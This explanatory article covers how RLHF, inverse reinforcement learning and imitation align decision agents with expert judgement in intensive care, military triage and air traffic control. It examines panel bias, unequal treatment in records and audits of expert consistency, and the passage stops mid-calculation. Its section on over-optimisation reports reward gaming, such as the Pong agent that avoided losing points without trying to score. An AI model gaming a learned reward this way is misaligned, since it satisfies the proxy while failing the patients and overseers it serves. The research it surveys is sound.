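# Aligning a specialised decision agent with expert judgement: RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning and how they fail

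## How an agent can learn from expert judgement

A decision agent is a computer system that recommends or takes actions in one professional field, such as drug treatment in intensive care. One way to build one is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make choices that earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. The reward is obvious in chess, where the rules define a win, but doctors, judges and air traffic controllers have no such score to offer, only a trained sense of which decision is better. Two families of methods are meant to turn that sense into a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits the reward to what experts say about options they are shown. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from decisions experts have already made. Both are meant to capture the target judgement, which is the professional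 judgement the agent should follow, as distinct from the labels and records that stand in for it.

Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from intensive care. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 15 of which used versions of MIMIC, a database of records from one Boston hospital. They also report that only 9% of intensive-care treatment recommendations rest on randomised trials, so much depends on the doctor's judgement.

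### A running example

In an invented intensive care unit, a decision agent advises on patients with low blood pressure. Once an hour, it reads the patient's record and recommends either intravenous fluids or a vasopressor. The fluids (sterile salty water) maintain the volume of blood. A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by squeezing the vessels, mainly the arteries, as the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* explains. Doctors face this choice in practice. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes decision making for low blood pressure as "not standardized" and points out that a strategy relying more on fluids and one relying more on vasopressors may work equally well for the same patient.

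Four terms describe the agent's task. The situation is what the record shows about the patient at a given hour: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, age, and drugs already being given. The action is the treatment. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, and doctors have policies too, even if nobody has written them down. The reward is a number that scores an action in a situation.

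In symbols, the situation (researchers usually call it the state) is $s$, the action is $a$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward is $r(s,a)$. Since each treatment changes the patient's condition an hour later, a policy needs a score over the whole stay, which is its value:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

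The sum adds up the rewards at each hour $t$ until the end of the stay at $T$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the patients and courses of illness that would occur under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward ten hours later keeps about 82% of its weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest value, so anything that $r$ leaves out has no influence on the search.

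### Why the reward is hard to write down

An engineer might first try a reward that rises with blood pressure. Since a vasopressor raises blood pressure, an agent trained on that reward would learn to keep increasing the dose, and the reward would not account for the harm that high doses can do. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test environment for treatment agents, uses a reward for treating sepsis that is based on a standard score of organ failure and includes a penalty for vasopressor use.

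Futoma and colleagues used a different reward, which stays at 1 when mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) is above 65 mmHg and falls in stages to 0 at 28 mmHg. Like a clinician, it tolerates moderately low pressure in a patient who passes enough urine. Raising pressure far above 65 earns no extra reward. However, the reward includes no penalty for using the drug, so a policy that reached 65 with a heavy dose would score as well as one that reached it with a bag of fluid. This flaw did no harm in their study, because they used the reward only to evaluate policies after training, but an agent trained on it would have no incentive to limit the drug.

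A designer who adds a penalty for the drug must also decide how large it should be. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, on low blood pressure during surgery, shows how such numbers set the relative weight of different outcomes. Its reward function gives +15 if a patient avoids acute kidney injury for three days, −15 if not, and −1.75 for every spell of low pressure. Leaving discounting aside, one kidney injury therefore counts as much as about 17 spells of low pressure. An anaesthetist could say that the injury is much worse than one spell, but few could say whether it is 10, 17 or 30 times worse.

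Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty with driving. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could state the exact weights to give a safe following distance, speed and a preference for the middle lane. They add that a goal may be easy to state in English, even as "personal happiness", but is of no use until someone expresses it as a computable function of the situation.

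It is less clear how much the choice of reward matters in practice. *medR* (2026) argues that hand-made clinical rewards generalise poorly from one disease to another. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis agent whose reward was chosen on good clinical grounds, but whose learned policy gave lower doses of fluids and vasopressors to severely ill patients. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) trained policies for 11,739 patients on three rewards: one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on the estimated risk of death, and one on survival alone. In contrast to the sepsis example, a follow-up, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, reports that policies under different rewards were largely similar, and slightly more conservative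 than the clinicians.

That is some reassurance, but it is limited. The 2021 study allowed only four actions (nothing, fluids, vasopressors or both) and no choice of dose, which left little room for the excessive drug use that a missing drug penalty would produce. None of its three rewards included such a penalty, so they could agree with one another and still differ from a doctor's judgement.

### Training on outcomes

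A designer can avoid some of this weighing by rewarding the result that everyone wants. Several sepsis agents receive a fixed positive reward if the patient survives, an equal negative one if the patient dies, and no other reward. The best known, the AI Clinician, learned to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors to maximise the patient's chance of being alive after 90 days.

Survival rewards are simple and harder to get wrong, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes, but they are sparse. The agent receives one number at the end of a stay that may contain dozens of decisions, so it needs data from many patients to learn which decisions mattered. Liu and colleagues also object to the AI Clinician's goal because events outside intensive care affect 90-day survival, and because doctors care about physiological stability and kidney failure as well as death. Given the uncertainty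 about rewards, *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, by Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, uses 20,496 intensive-care stays to compare a mortality-only reward with one that also rewards blood pressure. The added reward gives the agent more to learn from, but designers must again choose how much weight to give each part.

Training an agent on outcomes has an advantage over every form of learning from experts because it may show that the experts are wrong. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start a second vasopressor, vasopressin. According to CHEST Physician, starting earlier was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital than usual care. In the same article, Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care specialist, warns against concluding that the method decides better than clinicians.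 She reads the result as support for earlier vasopressin, which guidelines already recommend.

Nobody can let an untrained agent experiment on patients, so it must learn from old records, which hold no evidence about treatments that doctors never gave. When outcomes are late, rare or only part of what a profession cares about, an agent often learns better from expert judgement, but it may learn the experts' mistakes along with their skill.

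### Imitation, IRL and RLHF

The plainest way to use experts is to copy them. Imitation, in its basic form of behaviour cloning, takes a set of $N$ recorded situations and the experts' actions in them, and looks for the policy that makes those actions most probable. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the objective, which amounts to:

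$$\pi_{\text{copy}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

For the blood-pressure agent, this is an ordinary prediction task with no reward. Given the chart at 3 a.m., the agent predicts whether the doctor gave fluids or a vasopressor. The method needs few resources and is often a sensible baseline, but it reproduces doctors' habits and mistakes in proportion to how often they occur, and it has little relevant data when a patient is unlike those in the records.

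IRL starts from the same demonstrations, meaning recorded sequences of situations and actions, but uses them to infer what the doctors would have to care about for their decisions to make sense. Suppose the charts show that doctors stop raising the dose once pressure reaches 65, and tolerate 60 in a patient who passes plenty of urine. A reward that penalises use of the drug and credits urine output would account for both habits. The developer then trains a new policy on the inferred reward. Only two of the 21 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed learned a reward this way. One was on propofol, a sedative, and its inferred reward suggested that clinicians attended more to the stability of heart and breathing than to oxygenation.

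Inferring the doctors' reward should be more useful than copying their actions when conditions change. If the unit acquires a faster-acting vasopressor, the doctors' old choices are out of date, but their priorities may be unchanged. This argument depends on recovering the right priorities, which Abbeel and Ng's method does not guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$, such as whether pressure is low or a collision has just occurred. A policy that accumulates the same discounted total of every feature as the expert must then earn the same reward, whatever the true weights $w$ are. Their algorithm finds a policy that comes close to those totals, so it can perform nearly as well as the expert on the current task even with the wrong weights, but the errors in the weights would begin to matter if the drug or hospital changed.

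In RLHF, the developer asks experts directly for their judgement. For example, an intensive-care doctor sees a patient's chart with two proposed treatments and says which is better. This is called a pairwise comparison; ratings and corrections can serve the same purpose. From many such answers the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that scores actions. This usually involves assuming that the chance of preferring one option rises with the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that scores well on the reward model. Doctors can compare treatments that no chart contains and recognise a good plan they would not have thought of, but their time is expensive and their answers don't have the consequences of a choice at the bedside. Recorded decisions are cheaper to collect and had real consequences,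 but the developer has to guess the reasons for them.

### Origins

The modern literature on IRL begins with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which defined the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper also identified the central difficulty, which is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner could match an expert without resolving that ambiguity. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then introduced a probabilistic method suited to noisy and imperfect behaviour. Economists study a closely related problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes structural econometrics as an effort to recover people's objectives from data, with the best policy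 as a by-product.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced RLHF in its current form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train agents for tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot write down or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the model's scores and produced new clips to compare. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Developers have since applied the method widely to language models, where qualities such as helpfulness are just as hard to write as a formula.

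The success of 2017 carries over only partly to the professions. Most of the raters were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, but specialists disagree about whether a patient in shock should be given fluids, and the right answer may not be clear for days.

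### From target judgement to trained policy

An agent trained by RLHF or IRL is several steps removed from the judgement it is supposed to follow:

*target judgement → expert's actual judgement → recorded label → learned reward → trained policy*

A label here means a comparison, rating, correction or charted decision that the developer has on file. Each arrow depends on an assumption.

| Link | Assumption | A failure in the blood-pressure example |
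|---|---|---|
| Target judgement to actual judgement | The developer has chosen the right experts. | The panel comes from one hospital with a local habit of giving too much fluid. |
| Actual judgement to recorded label | The experts are consistent. | A doctor chooses fluids on Monday and a vasopressor on Friday for the same chart. |
| Recorded label to learned reward | The fitting method has a correct model of how experts choose. | Doctors gave fluids because no infusion pump was free, and IRL treats this as a preference for fluids. |
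| Learned reward to trained policy | The reward holds up under optimisation. | Training settles on a treatment that the reward model scores highly and every doctor on the panel would reject. |

Errors at one step carry over to later steps, which do not reveal them. If the panel has a bad habit, a reward model can predict every one of the panel's answers, and the agent will still learn the habit. Good agreement with the labels is therefore weak evidence of agreement with the target judgement.

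Training a policy on a learned reward can fail even when the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues tested this with simulated answers that contained no human error. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true goal, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, producing endless rallies. Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation: training keeps raising the learned score while quality by the target judgement stalls or falls. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented it in Pong, where clips and answers were easy to get. In intensive care, however, each new answer takes a specialist's time, and the agent's new proposals cannot be tried on a patient just to see what happens.

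## Choosing whose judgement the agent should follow

Before collecting comparisons, a developer has to decide whose judgement counts as right. The choice often happens by default, because the developer has one hospital's records or a few colleagues willing to answer questions. There are at least five possible targets: one trusted expert, the average practitioner, a consensus panel, a written guideline, and what experts would decide after reflection. All five lead to the same answer in easy cases, but in hard cases the agent's recommendation depends on which one the developer picked.

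### Five possible targets

One trusted expert gives the most coherent target. A single intensive-care doctor is more likely than a group to weigh drug harm against low blood pressure the same way from case to case, and she can explain her reasoning. If she is better than her colleagues, the agent can bring her skill to hospitals that lack it, though it can also copy her mistakes. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents working in electronic health records, bases each task on a written request for advice that a board-certified subspecialist had already answered. Eleven clinicians then checked that the tasks reflected the answers faithfully and raised no safety problems. They did not answer the cases themselves, so the standard for each task is still one specialist's opinion.

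Following the average practitioner limits the influence of any one doctor's habits, and doctors will recognise the result as normal practice. But the average can be a plan that no doctor would choose. If half the doctors would give a litre of fluid and the other half would give no fluid and start a vasopressor, the average plan is half a litre with half a dose of vasopressor. An agent that follows the average also cannot improve on it.

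Members of a consensus panel can correct one another's slips and have to give reasons. Their agreement may still depend more on the most senior member's opinion than on the arguments, and some questions have no consensus. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that triage, deciding which patients to treat first, has no single gold standard, because the values involved depend on context and experts may never agree on one set of preferences.

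A written guideline is public, and an auditor can check the agent against it. Its writers can revise it when the evidence changes, without recruiting anyone. It is weakest on finely balanced decisions at the bedside, where an agent's advice would be most useful.

The last candidate is the judgement experts would reach with more time, fuller facts and the best objections to consider. This is probably closest to what people mean by good judgement, but nobody can observe it. A developer can approximate it by asking doctors to reassess a case a week later or to read a colleague's reasons before deciding. These procedures may lead to different answers, though, and it is not obvious which of them counts as reflection.

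*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues) includes a scenario in which the agent's possible targets conflict. An army medic has two casualties: a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries, and an enemy fighter with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The written rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties, so only the injuries matter. A medic with strong loyalty to the unit would treat the soldier first whatever the injuries. A panel of medics might split, and the loyal medic might agree with the rule when not under pressure.

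### In the Moment

That scenario comes from In the Moment, a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up for decisions of this kind. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains the idea by analogy with medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's boundary falls within the spread of boundaries that experts draw. DARPA proposed to do the same for battlefield triage by mapping an algorithm's decisions into the range of decisions made by trusted people. In a blinded test, triage professionals would say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, likewise defines trust as willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

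The 2022 plan was to compare an algorithm with a group of experts. In much of the later work, the aim is to match one person. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation.

#### Measuring a medic's attributes

The programme describes each person by attributes, which are tendencies that lead competent people to choose differently in the same situation. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) takes six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. These include risk aversion, a preference for continuing to treat the current patient, and moral desert, the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well.

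In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measured attributes by combining psychological questionnaires with probes, which are short triage scenarios that each force a choice bearing on one attribute. For the attribute they call value of life, a high scorer treats several moderately injured patients to save more lives overall, while a low scorer treats the most critical one.

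A medic who tends to favour saving the most lives will not do so every time, so Cohn and colleagues record a spread of scores instead of an average. They turn these scores into a smooth curve with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at each observed score and adds the bumps together. They estimated from preliminary analyses that a reliable curve needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but the first structured test of trust used about 12 per attribute and the next used six, so any one medic's profile is rough.

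#### Matching an algorithm to the profile

Hu and colleagues steered language models through prompts, without retraining. Each prompt defines an attribute and asks for a high or low level of it. The program collects five answers under the "high" prompt and five under the "low" one, then counts answers from the prompt that matches the target as votes for an option and answers from the other prompt as votes against it. With Llama 2 13B, the best of four open models, this raised the share of choices that matched the target from 49% to 83% for high targets and from 51% to 86% for low ones. The test had 62 scenarios, and researchers wrote the answer labels to be obvious. The test shows that a model can follow a definition of fairness or risk aversion, which is easier than reproducing a particular medic's decisions.

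Adams and colleagues, at Kitware, split the task in two. A language model estimates how strongly each option expresses the attribute on a scale from 0 to 100, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the person's target value $k^*$:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\,\left|\hat{k}(s,a)-k^*\right|$$

Here $\hat{k}(s,a)$ is the estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$. In the army example, the model rated treating the soldier at 100 for in-group bias and treating the enemy fighter at 0. For a medic with a target of 90, the distances are 10 and 90, so the algorithm selects the soldier for treatment.

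Unlike RLHF, where a higher reward is always better, this method gives each attribute a target level, and overshooting it is as bad as falling short. The developer can also change the target for a new medic without training anything. But the method controls only the attributes someone thought to name, and someone has to supply values for them. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which tests models against arbitrary mixes of values, needs a value for every pairing of response and attribute.

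#### Scoring the match

The simplest alignment score compares averages. With attribute values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\bar{k}$ as the average value of the options the algorithm chose, it is

$$\text{alignment}=1-\left|\bar{k}-k^*\right|$$

An algorithm that averages 0.7 against a target of 0.9 scores 0.8. Adams and colleagues report that matching improved this score by 31% on average over an unaligned baseline. However, because the score uses only averages, an algorithm that alternates between 0 and 1 gets the same score as one that always chooses 0.5, even though any medic could tell them apart.

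Cohn and colleagues compare whole distributions instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the person's distribution $P$ and the algorithm's distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D$ measures how far one distribution departs from another, and $M$ is the even mixture of the two. The divergence is 0 when the person and the algorithm behave identically and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when their choices never overlap. Before this change, when the target was a single number, scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions designed to match perfectly.

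#### What the evaluations found

In a dry run with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. After they simplified the scenarios and added injury-severity scores, the next study found that alignment predicted trust and delegation for value of life, but not for quality of life, the tendency to favour patients likely to recover good function. They found a link for quality of life only after rescoring the same data with a new method, which infers a person's profile by comparing their answers with those of a larger reference group. The new method may well be better, but it needs a fresh test because the researchers developed it after seeing the first result fail.

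The evaluation lead's slides report more consistent findings. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, on four attributes: merit focus (whether a patient is to blame for the situation), affiliation with the medic's unit, personal safety, and searching for new casualties versus staying with current ones. Alignment and trust had a correlation of about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Each medic saw algorithms chosen to be the most and least aligned with them, which tends to make the correlation larger than it would be among ordinary algorithms. When medics had to choose between an aligned algorithm and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with the low correlation, because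 a weak preference can still decide most head-to-head choices. The team includes two of Kitware's developers, so it is not fully independent.

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a similar trial with British medics, who learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design but reports no results. The DARPA programme has moved to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions in this phase, up from 60% in the triage phase.

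Delegation is a flawed measure of success because people may delegate to an agent because it shares their faults. For example, a medic loyal to their own unit could come to trust an algorithm because it favours that unit, in breach of the rule on neutral treatment. In the Moment offers a way to represent disagreement among experts without averaging it away, and some evidence that medics prefer an agent that decides as they do. It does not settle whose profile the agent should have when the patient, the commander and the medic would each choose a different one.

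### How a panel becomes unrepresentative

Most developers who learn from experts use a panel, and they rarely draw it at random from the profession. Someone writes to colleagues, who suggest others, and the panel ends up resembling their professional network. For example, the clinicians who checked *PhysicianBench* were recruited through institutional networks at Stanford. Nine of the 11 worked in internal medicine or one of its branches, and all had five to 12 years' experience.

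Even a panel that looks balanced can be narrow in some respect. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) used a human comparison group of ten US primary care physicians, selected partly for their experience of urgent care or telemedicine, and describes the group as broadly representative of American primary care. The physicians held a mix of medical degrees and two had international qualifications, but none had more than nine years of experience after residency. The group therefore included nobody who had practised for 20 years and seen several treatments come into fashion and go out again.

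*LiveClin* (2026) balanced seniority by collecting three answers to every case from attending physicians and three from physicians of higher rank. Its comparison group had 78 physicians, 43 attending and 35 of higher rank. Specialties were less balanced. Of the 31 internists, 20 were generalists or geriatricians, while nephrology and endocrinology had one doctor each. On a kidney question, the one nephrologist's habits could be mistaken for the view of the specialty.

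These three groups helped to build or calibrate tests, and nobody trained an agent on their judgements. But the same recruitment habits would shape a training panel, as would where the doctors work and how they are paid. A panel drawn from one country or type of institution would reflect its drug supply, staffing and legal worries. A teaching hospital with a specialist on site all night can start a vasopressor early and watch the patient closely, while a small hospital may have good reason to wait. A flat fee per case appeals most to doctors with flexible hours or lower earnings, and is least likely to attract the busy senior specialist whose judgement the developer wanted.

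### Reweighting a panel, and where it stops working

Suppose that the blood-pressure project recruits 100 doctors, 80 from teaching hospitals and 20 from community hospitals. The developer asks whether they would start a vasopressor early in a certain kind of patient. Of the teaching-hospital doctors, 70% say yes, and of the community doctors, 40%. The panel as a whole shows

$$0.8\times0.70+0.2\times0.40=0.64$$

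or 64% in favour. But the agent will work in a region where 30% of the doctors are in teaching hospitals and 70% in community hospitals. Support there is

$$0.3\times0.70+0.7\times0.40=0.49$$

A clear majority has become an even split, although no doctor has changed their mind. An agent trained to follow the majority would recommend the early vasopressor based on the first figure but not the second.

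To correct the panel, the developer weights each doctor by their group's share where the agent will be used, divided by that group's share of the panel. A teaching-hospital doctor gets $0.3/0.8=0.375$ and a community doctor $0.7/0.2=3.5$, so one community answer counts for more than nine from teaching hospitals. Such uneven weights make the estimate less precise, and the panel of 100 carries about as much information as an evenly weighted one of 39. The 95% interval around 49% runs from roughly 34% to 64%, too wide to show which option most doctors in the region favour. A panel of ten with the same mix would give an even less precise estimate, because two community doctors would hold 70% of the weight.

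Reweighting also assumes that the community doctors on the panel resemble those who are not on it. If the developer found them through a university network, they may practise more like the doctors who taught them than like other community doctors, and giving them more weight would amplify the error.

It fails entirely for a group that nobody sampled, since there are no answers to multiply. Suppose a fifth of the region's doctors work in small rural hospitals, none of them are on the panel, and the 49% holds for the other four-fifths. Regional support could then be anywhere from 39%, if no rural doctor favours the early vasopressor, to 59%, if all of them do, and only asking rural doctors will narrow that range.

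The 49% figure is right for an agent meant to follow the average practitioner in the region, but may be wrong for other targets. If teaching-hospital doctors prefer early treatment because they have read newer evidence, a developer who wants the best-informed judgement should keep their weight unchanged. If they prefer it because they have more nurses, the agent needs staffing information as an input, and a single regional figure would be misleading for both kinds of hospital.

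Some methods learn from data how much weight to give each group's judgements. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, simulated a model that combines physicians' and community members' judgements in this way. The model gave physicians more weight as community feedback became noisier, and the community more weight as physicians became more biased. This is sensible if both groups are trying to estimate the same thing. When patients and doctors want different things, the noise in a group's feedback has little bearing on how much influence it should have.

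### Unequal treatment in old records

A developer who trains an agent on charts doesn't have to recruit a panel, but the agent learns from every decision in the archive, including unfair ones. Suppose doctors started vasopressors an hour later for one group of patients than for others who were equally ill. Behaviour cloning would copy the delay wherever the record reveals who belongs to the group. Deleting the field for race or sex may not help, because language, postcode or insurance can act as a proxy for it. IRL could be worse, by inferring a reward that favours late treatment for those patients.

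The same methods can also help find the problem. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) uses IRL to identify courses of treatment that depart from the consensus in hospital records, removes them, and compares the reward patients accumulate before and after the removal. A large gain means a group often received something other than the usual care. In patients with low blood pressure, the gain was larger for Black patients than for White patients, which suggests unequal care. The researchers could not reproduce the result in patients with sepsis. They suggest that clearer guidelines and the need to act quickly make bias less likely there. If so, records are most likely to be biased in areas of medicine where practice varies widely.

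This check can miss worse treatment of a whole group because the consensus comes from the same records. If a hospital routinely treated one group worse, that treatment is the consensus for the group, and removing the outliers would leave it in place. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) proposes a method that could catch this. The method learns a treatment policy from one group of sepsis patients, applies it to another, and compares the policy's recommendations with the care the second group received. A difference is a reason to examine the charts, but it does not prove unfairness, because the groups may have differed in ways that the doctors could see but the records do not show.

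## Measuring how consistent the experts are

If a doctor on the panel chooses fluids on Monday and a vasopressor on Friday for the same chart, at least one of those labels does not reflect her settled judgement. A consistency audit is a small study that measures how often this happens and how much of the panel's disagreement has other causes. It is best done before the main labels are collected, because its results show how many labels the developer needs and how closely any model could fit them.

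### How to run an audit

Suppose ten intensive-care doctors read the same 60 charts and score the treatment plan proposed in each from 0 to 100. Two weeks later they score a second batch, in which the developer has hidden 20 of the original 60. The doctors have agreed to a study that may contain repeats, but they don't know which charts these are. In the repeated charts, the developer changes details that should not matter, such as the bed number and the order of the laboratory results, so that the doctors don't simply remember their earlier scores.

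Each score can then be split into parts:

$$y_{ijt}=\mu+c_i+\ell_j+p_{ij}+o_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the score that doctor $j$ gives to case $i$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $c_i$ is the quality of the plan as the panel sees it, and $\ell_j$ is the doctor's leniency, a steady tendency to score everything high or low. The term $p_{ij}$ is her particular response to this case. For example, a doctor who worries about fluid in the lungs will mark down a plan with three litres of fluid more than her colleagues do. The term $o_{ijt}$ covers whatever changes between one reading and another, such as tiredness or the case she has just seen. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call variation in leniency level noise, variation in responses to particular cases pattern noise, and variation within one person over time occasion noise.

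The hidden repeats measure occasion noise directly, because the doctor and the case stay the same. If the average squared difference between a doctor's two scores is 200, the variance from occasion noise is half of that, or 100. Scores from two different doctors on the same case differ because of occasion noise, leniency and pattern noise. If their average squared difference is 600, the three variances add up to 300. Suppose the doctors' average scores over the 60 shared cases show that leniency has a variance of 50. That leaves 150 for pattern noise.

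| Source of variation | Variance in the example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 50 | Subtract each doctor's average, or ask for comparisons, in which leniency cancels out. |
| Response to particular cases | 150 | Ask for reasons, and decide whether the agent should follow the majority. |
| Change over time | 100 | Ask again on another day and average the answers. |

Without the repeats, the last two rows would merge into a single figure of 250, and the developer could not tell a doctor with a considered minority view from one who was guessing.

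*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) included a small audit of this kind, with ordinary ChatGPT users instead of professionals. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, so the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would be about 57% to 79%, so an audit needs a few hundred repeats for a precise figure.

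### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

MUFASA, a European research project on automation in air traffic control, gave controllers the same problems more than once without their noticing. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the main experiment, which had 16 participants from the Shannon control centre in Ireland: twelve en-route controllers, three trainees near the end of their training, and one tower controller. In each two-minute simulation, two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the participant had to change the heading or speed of at least one. To disguise the repeats, the researchers rotated each traffic pattern to make four versions and renamed the entry and exit points.

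About two weeks later, the controllers handled the same traffic again, with advice they believed was automated. Half of the advice actually came from the controller's own earlier solutions, and half from a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. They accepted 75% of the advice based on their own solutions and 57% of the advice based on a colleague's, and responded about a second faster to their own. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised any of the advice.

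Even so, they rejected 61 (24%) of the 256 suggestions that were based on their own solutions, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. Westin's thesis gives 64 (25%).

The obvious explanation is that controllers solve the same conflict differently on different days. But they may also have distrusted the machine, or disliked taking advice from anyone, even a colleague. The display may not have shown clearly why a solution was good. The unaided session always came first, so some controllers may have learned from it and decided that their first solution was poor.

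Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to separate these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. In some runs they told five experienced controllers that the advice came from a colleague, and in others that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the test could not show whether they distrusted machines or advice in general. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Nine trainees accepted advice equally often with a plain display and with a more informative one. The paper also reports that the "own" solutions in the original experiment were a mixture of exact copies and averages of what a controller had done over several repeats, so some controllers may have rejected a solution that was not exactly their own.

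The 24% therefore does not measure repeat agreement. Controllers accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own, so accepting a solution does not show that they would have chosen it. A rejection may also be due to any of the other causes.

The same group measured consistency more directly in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015). Fourteen controllers and trainees solved one conflict four times without advice, with mirrored versions and decoy scenarios to hide the repetition. Eleven of them steered the aircraft they controlled the same way, either behind the other aircraft or in front of it, in at least three of the four runs. This is weak evidence of consistency, because someone choosing by coin toss would do the same 62.5% of the time, which is about nine people out of 14.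 Six made the same choice all four times, which is stronger evidence because chance would produce about two.

The controllers were much less consistent on finer details. Only three of the 14 chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction of turn in at least three runs. An audit should therefore measure consistency at the level of detail that the agent will learn. If intensive-care doctors were consistent about whether a patient needs a vasopressor but not about the dose, a developer could train the agent on the first decision and leave the dose to a protocol.

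### Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations in which physicians marked whether a language model's answer met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. These covered 29,511 cases, each of which was one answer marked against one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases.

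Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds high, but two physicians who marked at random with the same pass rate would also agree often. They would both say "met" in $0.77^2=0.593$ of cases and both say "not met" in $0.23^2=0.053$, which makes 64.6% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, gives the observed agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.775-0.646}{1-0.646}\approx 0.36$$

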